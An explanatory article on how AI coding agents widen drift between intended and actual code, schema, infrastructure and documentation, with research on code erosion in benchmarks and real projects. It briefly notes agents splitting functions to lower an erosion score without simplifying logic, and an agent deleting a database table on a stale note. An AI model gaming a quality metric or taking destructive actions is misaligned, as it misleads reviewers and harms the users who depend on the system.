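# Hidden drift from AI-made code, schema and configuration changes, and how such changes are checked before production

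## What is drift, and how does a change reach production?

In software engineering, drift is a growing gap between a system as its makers intend or describe it and the system as it is. For example, a design may assign all price calculations to one part of a program when three parts now do them, or a file may list four servers when the company runs five. Each edit that widened the gap may have been sensible on its own, and often nobody notices the gap until a later change goes wrong. AI agents now make some of these edits. They are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps, running commands and editing files themselves, and they write code, restructure databases and change server settings.

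### One change at a small shop

The owner of an imaginary online lamp shop wants customers to be able to enter a discount code when they pay. The shop keeps its program in a repository, which stores files and their history. A developer gives the request to an agent.

The agent works separately from the live shop. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, Copilot, one such agent, reads and edits code and runs tests and linters in its own temporary environment. Linters do a simple form of static analysis, which means inspecting code for faults or bad patterns without running it. Copilot saves its edits in steps, called commits, on a branch, which is a separate line of work in the repository. For the lamp shop, the agent edits the checkout page and adds a line to a settings file to cap discounts at 20. It also writes a migration, a script that changes a database's structure, to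 add a "discount" column to the orders table.

Next the agent opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others can review before anyone merges it. GitHub's *About pull requests* says the page shows the description and comments, the commits, the results of automated checks, and a line-by-line view of the changes. The automated checks are build-time checks, which are tests or rules that run on a proposed change before merge or release. One of the shop's tests orders a 40-euro lamp with a ten percent discount code and confirms that the price is 36 euros. When the agent is Copilot, GitHub by default doesn't run automated workflows on its pull request until a person approves them, because a workflow may have access to passwords and other secrets, and the agent may have edited the workflow itself.

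Then a person reads the change. A team can make this review compulsory. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* describes repository rules that disable the merge button until the required checks pass and another collaborator approves. A gate is a point that a change cannot pass until a stated check succeeds, as in this case. The developer who asked Copilot for the discount feature may also approve the change, but GitHub does not count that approval towards the required number, so a second developer must approve it when the rule is on.

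Merging puts the change into the main branch, from which the team builds its releases, but customers don't see it yet. At release, the migration runs on the real database and the new program goes to production, the live system that users and their data depend on. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* recommends a staged rollout for both program and configuration changes. Engineers release to a small share of machines or traffic first and widen it if the measurements stay normal. If something odd turns up, they should roll back first and diagnose afterwards. Rollouts are staged because testing doesn't catch every problem. Hilton (2017), an engineer at Google, wrote that live traffic tends to surprise even teams that have tested diligently.

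Some changes bypass this process. An engineer handling an outage can log in and edit a server's settings directly, and so can an agent with the same credentials.

### Code, schema and configuration

The discount feature involved changes to code, schema and configuration. Google's *Configuration Design and Best Practices* similarly divides a system into the software, the data it works with, and the configuration, which is roughly the interface through which people modify the system's behaviour. On the data side, an agent usually changes the schema, which is the declared structure of stored or exchanged data, such as tables, columns, types and constraints. These categories overlap in practice. Some configuration files are really programs, and Google notes that procedures stored inside a database can amount to complex applications.

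Other parts of a program depend on a piece of code, and so does whoever edits it next. Suppose the agent copied the shop's price calculation into the checkout page instead of calling the existing function. At first the price is correct and the tests pass. A year later, the sales tax changes and a developer updates only one of the two copies, so the checkout page and the rest of the shop calculate different prices.

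The dependants of a schema are harder to list, since any program with access to the database may be one. The lamp shop has a refund program in a second repository. It adds up the item prices on an order and returns that sum to the customer, which was correct while customers paid full price. Once the "discount" column exists, someone who paid 36 euros for a 40-euro lamp gets 40 back. No error appears, because every value the refund program reads is valid.

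A setting can affect every running copy of a program at once. Google contrasts this with code, which usually changes in small, reviewed, tested steps: a single configuration option can alter behaviour dramatically, and configuration often lives in an environment that nobody has tested or can test. One bad firewall rule may lock engineers out of their own system. That fault is at least loud. Quieter ones come from settings that are correct in form and wrong in meaning, and units are a common culprit. The shop's new cap of 20 might mean 20 percent on the checkout page and 20 euros in the program that sends promotional emails. (A language model's prompt counts as configuration too, when a team ships it in a settings file.)

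Problems that go unnoticed are a recurring theme in the literature on technical debt, meaning shortcuts in code or design that make later changes slower or riskier. *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* (Ehsani, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) reviews 104 academic and practitioner sources on debt in AI-assisted development. It notes that problems such as duplicated code often cause no immediate failure, so reviewers easily overlook them. It also shows a pull request to a public project, primer/react, in which Copilot's code referred to files that did not exist and overrode configuration unsafely.

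### Four gaps

Researchers have studied the gap between code and intended design longer than any other kind of drift. *Understanding software architecture erosion* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses "architecture erosion" for the divergence of the implemented architecture from the intended one. A system's architecture is how it is split into parts and which parts may depend on which. *Agentic Generation and Evolution of Knowledge Models* (2026) uses "architectural drift" for much the same thing. The copied price calculation is a small case if, in the shop's design, only one module is meant to calculate prices. For Li and colleagues, the intended design is the one the team wants now, which may differ from the one it first wrote down. They also treat erosion as a tendency over time, so a violation introduced in one version and fixed in the next does not count.

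The refund program is an example of a mismatch between a schema and a program that uses it. A mismatch can also arise between two versions of the same program and their shared database. During an hour-long staged rollout, the old and new versions of the checkout page run on one database, and at least one of them may be working with a structure its developers did not write it for.

Many teams describe their servers, networks and databases in files, and a tool such as HashiCorp's Terraform creates them from those files. This is called infrastructure as code. Infrastructure drifts when it no longer matches the files. In an example from HashiCorp's *How can I prevent configuration drift*, someone logs into the cloud provider's website, deletes a virtual machine by accident and changes a time limit from 30 seconds to 3, but the files still describe the old arrangement. *Detecting and Managing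 Drift with Terraform*, an older HashiCorp guide, also lists resources that fail and changes made by other automation tools as causes of drift. Terraform cannot detect drift in anything it does not manage, such as an application that somebody installed by hand inside a virtual machine.

Finally, documentation drifts from code. This matters more now that developers also write it for agents, in plain-text context files with names like CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which an agent loads at the start of each session. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) compared such files with the code in 3,346 open-source projects. They estimate that 2.2 percent of 41,090 mentions of a folder or file were wrong, similar to the 3.5 percent in READMEs, the introductory files written for people. By the end of the study, developers or their agents had corrected 61 percent of the mentions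 left outdated when a folder or file disappeared, mostly in the same commit that moved the code. The rest had been out of date for a median of 59 days.

Code can break a written design rule without having drifted from it. In the same study, Ghimire and Damian tested 184 written rules about which parts of a program may import (use) which other parts or libraries. They confirmed that the code already broke 33 of these rules on the day they were written. In 26 of those 33 cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first context file, so it had not moved away from the documented design. The teams had apparently written down the architecture they wanted, and people or AI tools reading the file could not always tell that it described a goal rather than the existing code.

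*From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) uses "drift" more narrowly, to mean the distance between what a developer wanted from an agent and what the agent changed, scored from 0 to 100. Unrequested changes raise the score if they are risky or clearly out of scope. The score compares one change with one request, so a change could score 0 and still widen any of the four gaps. The lamp shop's discount feature did so even though the agent delivered exactly what the developer asked for.

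### Slow accumulation and the single destructive act

Most drift builds up from edits that each do little harm, and a team can usually repair any one of them. Li and colleagues describe an "incubation period" in which a system performs well although its internal structure has already eroded, but they add that erosion can also happen fast. By contrast, a destructive act, such as a command that deletes a table or a server, takes effect immediately and may be irreversible. It can happen without any earlier drift if an agent with broad permissions runs the wrong command.

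But drift can lead to damage the next time Terraform runs. If Terraform's files and records do not match the real infrastructure, it tries to reconcile them, and HashiCorp's *Manage resource drift* warns that this may unintentionally destroy or recreate resources. In the tutorial's harmless example, the reader builds a server from files, then manually replaces its firewall rules with a new set that opens a different port. An ordinary Terraform run would then try to undo the manual change.

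Suppose that in a busy week in December, an engineer at the lamp shop opens a port by hand so that the payment provider can connect, and never updates the files. In March an agent is asked to rename a label on the same server. It edits one line correctly and applies the files. Because the files have been out of date since December, applying them closes the port, and payments stop. Terraform prints a plan before it acts, listing what it proposes to create, change and delete, so an attentive reader could have caught the problem.

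Drift can have worse consequences than a closed port. Some properties of a server, such as the machine image it started from, cannot change while the server exists. When one of these differs from the configuration files, Terraform destroys the server and builds a new one, according to HashiCorp. Anything the team kept only on the old server may be lost.

Stale documentation can lead to the same kind of accident. For example, a note in the shop's repository might describe a table of archived orders as unused. The note was accurate when written, but the refund program has read that table since the spring. An agent tidying the database could follow the note and delete the table. Rolling back the program would restore the old code but not the deleted rows, which the shop could recover only from a backup.

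### What is old, and what agents alter

All of these gaps can arise without AI. Meir Lehman and Laszlo Belady began to formulate laws of software evolution in 1974, one of which is that a program in use grows more complex unless somebody works to prevent it. Dewayne Perry and Alexander Wolf described architectural erosion and drift in 1992. Li and colleagues gathered their 73 studies in a search that ended in May 2019, before today's coding agents existed. People were not especially good at repair either. Ghimire and Damian cite an industrial study in which teams had removed fewer than half of the detected violations after four months, and architects often changed the model to fit the code.

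Agents alter the conditions under which drift arises, starting with the volume of changes. By early 2026, an estimated 22 to 29 percent of active GitHub projects showed traces of agent use, according to Ghimire and Damian. That figure measures how widely agents are used, not how much they write. GitHub recommends Copilot for "nice to have" tasks at the bottom of a team's list and for work the team would not otherwise have started. Each of these tasks adds a pull request that somebody has to read.

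Developers may also understand a generated change less well than one they wrote by hand, because writing a change teaches them something about the system and helps them explain their choices later. Ehsani and colleagues warn that developers may merge generated code whose logic and assumptions they do not fully understand. GitHub argues, however, that its agent leaves a better trail than a developer working with an assistant on a private machine, where decisions are lost unless someone records them. It says every step the agent takes ends up in a commit or a log, though these records help only the people who read them.

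Agents also see little of the system. By default, GitHub Copilot can access context from only one repository. Administrators can widen what it reads, but it can still change only that repository in a single run. With the default settings, the agent at the lamp shop could not see the refund program. Agents also generally start each session knowing nothing about the project beyond the code and the files they load, although GitHub now offers some customers a preview feature that stores details between sessions.

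A new employee also starts with a partial view, but can ask colleagues. Ghimire and Damian found a project whose context file forbids a certain library in business code, even though that code imports it in 107 places. They argue that a newcomer who noticed this would ask someone, and might learn that the team is moving away from the library. An agent has the ban and the 107 imports, but cannot know about the move unless someone has written it down.

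## Does code get worse as AI agents keep extending it?

An agent that extends a program has to work with the code the last session left. A shortcut in that code may make the next change harder to make well, and shortcuts can pile up. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they do, using 36 programming problems. Each problem has three to eight steps, called checkpoints, for a total of 196. The agent writes a program from scratch at the first checkpoint. At each later one, it gets a new specification and has to extend its own earlier code, with no memory of the session that produced it.

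The specifications describe only how the program must behave when someone runs it or sends it a request. The agent chooses the internal design, including the files and functions, and never sees the tests. Many earlier benchmarks posed a complete task once or started the agent on code that people had written, so the agent never had to extend code shaped by its own early decisions.

### A shortcut in a search tool

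One of the problems is to build a tool that searches source code. At the first checkpoint, the tool only has to search Python files, either for an exact phrase or for a regular expression, which describes a text pattern. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++. The third adds searches by code structure, so one pattern can find every call to a function, whatever values are passed to it. The fourth adds more selective rules and automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java.

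The quickest way to pass the tests at the first checkpoint is to write code that assumes Python everywhere. At the second checkpoint, the agent must then either rework that code or copy it for each new language, and at the fifth it faces the same choice for three more. If the agent had kept all language-specific code behind one common interface, each new language would have been a self-contained addition. The first specification gives only a faint hint that other languages will follow, in that every search rule may include a list of languages, which for now can contain only Python.

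Orlanski and colleagues show a solution in which a single function had grown to 117 lines by the last checkpoint. It handled every kind of rule and every source of matches in one loop.

### Erosion and verbosity

The benchmark measures the condition of the code with two scores that a program can calculate after every checkpoint. It can't measure drift from an intended design because it doesn't give the agent one.

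Structural erosion builds on cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. A function that runs straight from top to bottom has a complexity of 1, and each decision, such as an "if" or a loop, adds 1. If the lamp shop's price function loops over the items in an order and checks for a discount code, its complexity is 3. Orlanski and colleagues combine complexity with length to give each function a "mass", then calculate how much of the program's mass sits in its most complex functions:

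- mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)
- erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions
- verbosity = lines flagged as wasteful or duplicated ÷ all lines

The square root keeps length from dominating. The cutoff of 10 follows Radon, a widely used code-analysis tool. The verbosity measure counts lines flagged by any of 137 rules the researchers wrote to catch wasteful patterns, such as a variable used only once, plus lines that duplicate the structure of other code. A line that is both flagged and duplicated counts once.

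Here is how erosion behaves in a tiny program with three functions, before and after an edit to the third.

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| B | 5 | 25 | 5 × 5 = 25 |
| C, before the edit | 9 | 25 | 9 × 5 = 45 |
| C, after the edit | 12 | 36 | 12 × 6 = 72 |

Before the edit, no function has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 0. Afterwards it is 72 / (16 + 25 + 72) = 72/113, or about 64 percent. But function C already held 45 of the program's 86 units of mass, or 52 percent, before the edit. Its share grew by about 11 points while the score rose by 64, mostly because C crossed the complexity threshold of 10. A small edit can therefore raise the score sharply, even though a function's complexity can go from 2 to 10 without affecting it.

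Conversely, splitting function C into two functions with complexities of 6 and 7 brings erosion back to 0, even though all eleven of its decisions are still in the program. Averaging over many programs smooths out such jumps, but an agent that knows the erosion score still has an incentive to split functions.

### What happened over the checkpoints

Orlanski and colleagues had 15 models write Python solutions to 36 problems, mostly in their makers' own coding tools, such as Claude Code and Codex. No model solved any problem from beginning to end. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8 percent of checkpoints.

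That figure comes from a strict rule under which tests from earlier checkpoints carry over, so a bug introduced at the second checkpoint can make all the later ones fail. Without the carried-over tests, GPT-5.5 succeeded at 28.1 percent of checkpoints. When the researchers counted only behaviour that the specification states or shows, it succeeded at 66.8 percent. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from old bugs and from cases the agent had to infer.

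Erosion rose in 77 percent of the runs and verbosity in 75.5 percent. The threshold can't explain all of this, because the complexity of the worst function in a program also grew, from an average of 27.5 to 69. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 began with a main function of 38 lines and a complexity of 13. By the eighth and last checkpoint, the function had 240 lines and a complexity of 92. The agent had replaced the standard library routine for reading command-line options with its own code, which repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options.

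Verbosity grew almost entirely through copying. Duplicated structure rose by 96 percent, while the density of flagged patterns rose by only 0.3 percent. In *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, Orlanski attributes this to a habit of copying and pasting code where a programmer ought to refactor it (reorganise it without changing what it does).

The benchmark gives good evidence that code structure declines, but much weaker evidence that the decline causes failures or other damage, at least over three to eight steps. The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled from the start of a problem to the end, but larger programs cost more to work on anyway. The correlation between erosion and the cost of the next checkpoint was only 0.17, compared with 0.50 for the number of lines. Erosion had practically no correlation with the next checkpoint's pass rate (−0.02), and changing the cutoff or how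 length enters the formula made little difference.

### Would people do better?

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues sampled up to 30 commits from each of 473 open-source Python repositories, ranging from hobby projects to major frameworks. Erosion averaged 34 percent in the latest versions of the repositories and 68 percent in the agents' programs, while verbosity averaged 19 percent and 44 percent. Erosion increased by 2.6 percentage points per checkpoint in the agents' code, compared with a median of 0.5 points between sampled commits in the repositories.

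The difference in level is large, and only 18 of the 473 repositories were more verbose than the agents' average. But the comparison isn't controlled, because nobody gave the 36 problems to human programmers. The repositories are maintained projects, many of them years old, whereas the agents' programs were new and growing fast. The fivefold difference in speed is also hard to interpret, because a checkpoint isn't equivalent to the interval between two sampled commits, which might cover an afternoon or a year.

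The verbosity score may also be biased against agents, because the researchers based some of their rules on wasteful code they had seen agents write. Duplication can also be deliberate. The Transformers library, which keeps separate files for each family of AI models, scored 45 percent on verbosity, slightly above the agents' average.

Human-written code also got worse, though less often. In the repositories where the researchers could compare first and last versions, erosion rose in 53 percent and verbosity in 68 percent. The agents' figure for verbosity was not much higher, at 75.5 percent.

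The tasks are artificial in ways that probably make agents look worse. No colleague reviewed the code, and nobody asked the agent to clean it up. The standard prompt told the agent to implement the specification completely and added, "That is all you need to do." A human contractor who was given those instructions and didn't know whether another request would follow might cut the same corners.

### Asking for better code

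Orlanski and colleagues therefore tried two other prompts on three OpenAI models. An "anti-slop" prompt warned against giant functions, heavy nesting, needless checks and similar faults. A "plan-first" prompt told the agent to plan, write a simple solution, check it and then refactor.

| Model | Erosion: standard | Anti-slop | Plan-first | Strict solve rate: standard | Anti-slop | Plan-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
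| GPT-5.3 Codex | 64% | 42% | 55% | 11.2% | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51% | 28% | 39% | 10.7% | 9.2% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 21% | 29% | 14.8% | 9.2% | 8.2% |

The anti-slop prompt cut erosion by a third to more than half, and verbosity by 28 to 36 percent. (The figure of "up to a third" in the paper's abstract understates the effect on erosion.) The code started out much cleaner but still got worse, by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt finished with better code than it began with.

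The prompts also raised the cost per checkpoint by 12 percent on average, and the strict solve rate fell in five of the six comparisons. The size of those falls is uncertain because each figure comes from a single run, and the largest loss under the anti-slop prompt, for GPT-5.5, was only 11 of 196 checkpoints.

### Newer models, with measurements

Those models are all older than the best ones of late 2026. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tested four newer models (GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash) on 35 SlopCodeBench problems. None is its maker's flagship, so the results may not apply to the strongest agents.

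The researchers tested whether measurements would help an agent while it works. After each turn in which the agent changed code, their tool sent it a list of every changed function with a complexity above 6, with instructions to bring them under the limit. Frequent messages might change an agent's behaviour whatever they contain, so a comparison group received the same instructions without the measurements. Other runs received no messages.

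The newer models still eroded their code when left alone. With the bare reminder, erosion in the finished programs was 70 percent for Luna, 53 for GLM, 43 for DeepSeek and 5 for Haiku. The reminder lowered these figures by 13 to 38 points, which implies that all four models would have ended above 40 percent without it. Haiku's low figure is due almost entirely to the reminder.

With the complexity reports, average erosion stayed at or below about 2 percent for every model at every checkpoint, even though each checkpoint started a new session. No prompt in the original study achieved a result nearly as strong. By the end, 94 to 97 percent of the functions that the tool had flagged met the limit.

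Some of this improvement comes from splitting functions, as in the example above. To find out how much, Chapados and colleagues took each function called from only one place and merged it back into its caller, in both groups. For Luna, GLM and DeepSeek, only 8 to 18 percent of the difference in erosion remained, so the agents had mostly cut long functions into pieces. But the total number of branches also fell by 14 to 21 percent in the same three models, and the code became less verbose. Programmers often split functions to make code readable, but the erosion score is the same if the split is at an arbitrary point and doesn't help.

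When the tool gave agents only a list of the changed lines their own tests had missed, erosion on SlopCodeBench rose for three of the four models.

Chapados and colleagues found no detectable change in the fraction of hidden tests that the tidier final programs passed. When agents received both the complexity and the test reports, the pooled estimate on SlopCodeBench was a loss of 1.7 points, with a 95 percent interval from a loss of 3.6 to a gain of 0.1. Another of their statistical models showed a small loss, so the pass rate may have fallen slightly. The newer AI models already scored close to the maximum on this measure, which is more lenient than strict solving, so better structure had little room to raise their scores. The researchers expect a benefit in much larger programs that agents extend for much longer. This is plausible, but nobody has yet run the experiment they propose to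 test it.

They also asked the same agents to update published projects to their next release. Erosion in these projects started at 33 percent on average, and with only the reminder it changed by less than a tenth of a point. Most of the code predated the agent's work, and one release is a short time. Still, the steep decline in SlopCodeBench occurred in programs that agents wrote from scratch, and a team that uses an agent on an established codebase shouldn't expect a similar decline after one release.

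### Is concentrated complexity bad?

Erosion depends on where a program's complexity sits, and that complexity has to go somewhere. In *Conserved amount, negotiable placement*, Sagenschneider (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 add sixty business rules, one after another, to two versions of a small Java web application. In the version built with the common Spring framework, a new rule is normally an extra statement in an existing function. In the version built with OfficeFloor, it is a new function that the developer links into a chain. Sagenschneider works for OfficeFloor. He repeated the sequence ten times for each version under each of five sets of instructions, for a total of 6,000 changes.

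When the agent received only the requests, total cyclomatic complexity rose from 404 to about 652 in the Spring version and from 351 to about 656 in the OfficeFloor version. Asking for well-structured code, or even giving the agent the formula for grading its structure, changed these totals only modestly, and all ten combinations ended between 597 and 694. In the Spring version, the instructions changed how the complexity was distributed. In the OfficeFloor version, only adding a second agent to review each change altered the distribution, making the complexity more concentrated.

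On this evidence, sixty rules require a roughly fixed amount of logic, and a falling erosion score may mean that the agent has moved the logic around without reducing how much the next reader has to understand. Sagenschneider also measured comprehension, cost and time, and the codebase with the more concentrated complexity did better on all three. That result deserves some weight because it goes against the framework he works on. It comes from one small application and one model, but it is consistent with the weak link between erosion and later failures in SlopCodeBench.

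Efforts to improve structure had a downside here as well. In most comparisons, they lowered the share of checkpoints that passed all the accumulated tests, although the agent implemented each new rule correctly at more than 99 percent of checkpoints.

### Building to a required design

SlopCodeBench leaves the design to the agent, whereas most companies already have a design. In *Constraint Decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) asked agents to build the same web service repeatedly, keeping the required behaviour identical while adding requirements for how to build it. The simplest tasks required only a particular web framework. Harder ones also required the code to be separated into layers, then a particular database, then a particular library for translating between the program's objects and the database's tables.

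Combinations of model and tool that did reasonably well on the simplest tasks passed a smaller share of test assertions at the most demanding level. The drop averaged 30 percentage points and ranged from 17 to 45, though Dente and colleagues warn that the exact size is uncertain.

Most of the failing programs followed the required architecture but behaved wrongly. The researchers scored a program as zero if an automatic check found that it broke a structural requirement, but scores still fell by an average of 28 points when they removed that penalty. For one model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, logic errors, often in database queries, accounted for about 71 percent of failed runs, and broken structural rules for only 1 percent.

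The demands also differed greatly in difficulty. Requiring the PostgreSQL database lowered scores by 19 points on average and requiring layers lowered them by 9, while requiring the translation libraries lowered them by less than 2. A database is an extra component that can fail, so much of the "decay" probably reflects a harder job rather than a clash with design rules.

These were single tasks with no later extensions, so they don't show decline over time. They do suggest that decline could start when an agent has to divide its effort between behaviour and structure, because a team that tests only one of them may lose the other. Dente and colleagues also removed features from existing applications and asked agents to rebuild those features in keeping with the surrounding code. GPT-5.2, the strongest model in that test, fully succeeded in 50 to 55 percent of attempts, and every other model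 succeeded in fewer than half. Newer models may well do better.

Requiring agents to follow a given program structure can also help. In *Skeleton Coding* (2026), agents received an outline of the program's structure along with the task. Their mean pass rate on SlopCodeBench rose from 71.7 to 89.2 percent. More detailed descriptions of the program's behaviour added at most 9.4 points across the benchmarks. Averaged over all benchmarks and models, the outlines reduced erosion by about a quarter compared with the task alone.

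The two kinds of structure affect the agent differently, which may explain why this seems to contradict the results of Dente and colleagues. A requirement to use PostgreSQL adds work, while an outline of the program's parts spares the agent a decision that is the hard part of SlopCodeBench. But someone has to write a good outline first, and for the search tool that person would need to foresee support for Go and Rust, just as the agent would have had to.

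### Do more capable models write more bloated code?

In *AI-Generated Smells*, Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby (2026) gave five models the same 90 programming-contest problems and counted "smells", patterns in working code that suggest poor design, such as overlong functions. The largest model, Qwen3-Coder with 480 billion parameters, wrote 11 overlong functions. A smaller Qwen3-Coder model wrote 7, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 5, and Llama 3.3, a weaker model, wrote none. With a detailed prompt that included coding standards and a template, the largest model's count rose to 13 and Gemini's to 8.

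This study did have a human control, one accepted human solution to each problem. Those solutions contained a single overlong function in total, but they kept temporary data in variables shared too widely, a fault the models avoided.

The counts are too small to support a general law. Zhu and colleagues also found that the large models' long functions were especially common in failed attempts at hard problems, where the code was meant to handle many special cases. Smaller models produced short programs that didn't come close to working, so a low count of long functions doesn't always indicate better code. The models also had one attempt each and couldn't run tests and revise.

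In a second experiment, a system of cooperating agents called MetaGPT, running on the largest Qwen model, built 20 complete applications. The number of architectural smells rose closely with the number of lines of code, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a collapse of design in larger programs, but the count would rise with size even if quality stayed the same, because more code has more places for a smell to occur. Evidence of declining quality would be a rise in the number of smells per line. The experiment also didn't test step-by-step extension, since each prompt asked for a complete program with a longer list of features.

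The SlopCodeBench results show no simple link between capability and bloat. From GPT-5.2 Codex to GPT-5.5, the strict solve rate rose from 9.7 to 14.8 percent, while erosion fell from 73 to 49 percent and verbosity from 50 to 32 percent. From Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7, the solve rate without carried-over tests also rose, from 17.3 to 20.9 percent, but erosion increased from 70 to 76 percent and verbosity from 43 to 48 percent.

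## Does the same decline appear in real software projects?

SlopCodeBench tested agents working alone on their own code. In a real project, colleagues review changes, users report bugs, and someone may clean up the code. But nobody can rerun the same project without AI, so researchers need another basis for comparison.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The study dated each adoption by the first commit that touched a Cursor settings file, and most fell between August 2024 and March 2025.

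A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading, because most software grows and gathers warnings anyway. The researchers therefore used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the adopting projects with the change in similar projects that did not adopt. Here is an invented example, using the average number of static-analysis warnings per project:

| | Before | After | Growth |
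|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that adopt Cursor | 200 | 300 | 50% |
| Similar projects that don't | 100 | 120 | 20% |

Without Cursor, the adopters' warnings would presumably have grown by 20 percent too, to 240. They have 300, 25 percent more than expected, and this excess is the method's estimate of Cursor's effect.

This comparison is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. If the adopters were about to start a big new version, for example, their warnings would have risen faster even without Cursor. To reduce this risk, He and colleagues picked 1,380 comparison projects that used the same programming languages and had been similarly active in the preceding months. They also found no significant difference in trend between the groups in the months before adoption. Neither step rules out a cause that the data don't record, such as a new lead developer who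 brings in Cursor and also prefers complicated code.

| Measure | Estimated change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6% (not significant) |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30.3% |
| Code complexity | +41.6% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% (not significant) |

The gain in lines added lasted only for the first two months, while the increases in warnings and complexity persisted. Both increases were larger in projects where the people who edited Cursor's settings also made at least 80 percent of the commits, as one would expect if Cursor caused them.

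The duplication result is a little surprising, since copying accounted for nearly all the growth in verbosity in SlopCodeBench. The tool used here usually counts a block as duplicated only if it repeats at least ten statements or 100 tokens (words and symbols), so it would miss many short copies.

### How much of this is simply more code?

The figures for warnings and complexity are totals for the whole codebase. Suppose the lamp shop's program grows from 10,000 to 20,000 lines and still has one warning per 100 lines. The number of warnings doubles from 100 to 200, although the average line is no worse than before.

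He and colleagues tested this explanation with a second statistical model, which tracks each project month by month and controls for codebase size and lines added. With these held constant, adopting Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9 percent higher. They conclude that the extra warnings came largely from the extra code, but that code written with Cursor was also more complex in itself.

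The second model also controls for the previous month's complexity, so its 9 percent is not a corrected version of the first model's 41.6 percent. The first model already controlled for lines of code, so the effect on warnings disappears in the second partly because of how that model is built. It is probably safest to say that code growth explains much of the increase in warnings, without giving a figure.

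The second model also suggests that projects slow down after warnings and complexity rise, whereas in SlopCodeBench erosion barely predicted later trouble. But He and colleagues doubt that rising warnings and complexity fully explain why the speed gain faded, because they estimate that complexity would have to rise about threefold to cancel it. They suspect that many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and used it less.

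Two later studies found similar increases with other tools. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, found that autonomous agents raised complexity and warnings whether or not a project had used an AI code editor before, but meaningfully sped up development only in projects that hadn't. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) divides projects by how much configuration for AI tools they had committed to the repository. After they adopted agents, complexity rose by 52.7 percent in projects with little configuration and by 26.7 percent in the rest. Warnings rose by 24.1 and 14.0 percent, though that comparison is weaker because warnings in the first group were already following a different trend before adoption. The configuration may not fully explain these differences, because teams that write instructions for their agents may be more careful in other ways too.

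### Following individual flaws

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, examined single commits instead of whole projects. They collected 302,579 commits made with GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin from 6,299 projects, identifying the tool by the author's account, email address or a "Co-authored-by" line.

The researchers ran static-analysis tools on the files affected by each commit, as they stood just before and just after it. They treated a warning as old if it appeared in both versions at about the same line, as introduced if it appeared only afterwards and on a line the commit had changed, and as fixed if it appeared only beforehand. For example, in a project called ArchiveBox, Claude Code wrote a routine that caught and ignored any error that occurred while loading a file. The tools flagged this on a new line, so the researchers counted the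 warning as introduced by that commit.

To see whether an issue survived, Liu and colleagues ran the tools on the latest version of the file, even if someone had renamed it, and looked for the same warning with similar code around it. (The one in ArchiveBox was gone within hours.)

The study found 484,366 issues introduced by commits from five AI assistants. Of these, 89.3 percent were code smells, 6.0 percent were errors that could make a program fail, and 4.7 percent were security issues. Overall, 9.1 percent of commits introduced at least one issue, ranging from 7.5 percent for Copilot to 14.8 percent for Gemini. The commits that introduced issues averaged more than 17 each.

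Of the 464,900 issues that the researchers could follow, 22.7 percent remained in the latest version. This figure is rough. When two of the researchers checked 99 issues by hand, they found that about 14 percent were not real problems and about 15 percent were mislabeled as surviving or resolved. An issue also counts as resolved if someone deletes the file for an unrelated reason.

Issues more than nine months old were about as likely to survive (22.8 percent) as those less than three months old (21.3 percent). This suggests that developers either fix a flaw fairly soon or leave it, though the age groups contain different commits and perhaps different kinds of work. In one project, Firecrawl, a maintainer took 42 days to repair a call written by Devin that used an undefined variable. In another, Devin added a web request without a time limit in December 2024, so the program could wait forever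 for a response. The flaw was still there when the researchers looked.

Liu and colleagues did not compare these commits with human ones, because developers often use AI without leaving a trace and the researchers could not identify a set of commits they knew to be purely human. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the share of flaws that lasted, 22.7 percent, is high or low, or whether the rate at which the commits introduced issues is. Earlier research that they cite found that smells in human-written code can also last a long time.

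The AI-authored commits also fixed 439,817 code smells, slightly more than the 432,748 they introduced. Some of these fixes may be cases where the commit replaced the flagged code, which also removed the warning. The commits introduced more errors than they fixed, and about 1.5 security issues for each one they fixed.

### Java projects whose architecture held steady

Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, used He and colleagues' method to study how a program's parts depend on one another. They compared 74 Java projects that had adopted agents with 77 similar ones that had not, from six months before adoption to six months after.

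They counted four kinds of architectural smell. Cyclic dependencies, in which parts of a program depend on each other in a ring, were by far the most common. If the lamp shop's order module uses its pricing module, and the pricing module uses the order module, nobody can change or test either one alone.

The number of smells hardly changed, with an estimated rise of 1.1 percent and a 95 percent interval from a fall of about 8 percent to a rise of about 11 percent. The amount of code grew by 12.8 percent more than in the comparison projects. The number of smells per thousand lines therefore fell by 6.7 percent, but Larsen and Moghaddam warn against calling this an improvement, because the projects had about as many smells as before, spread over more code.

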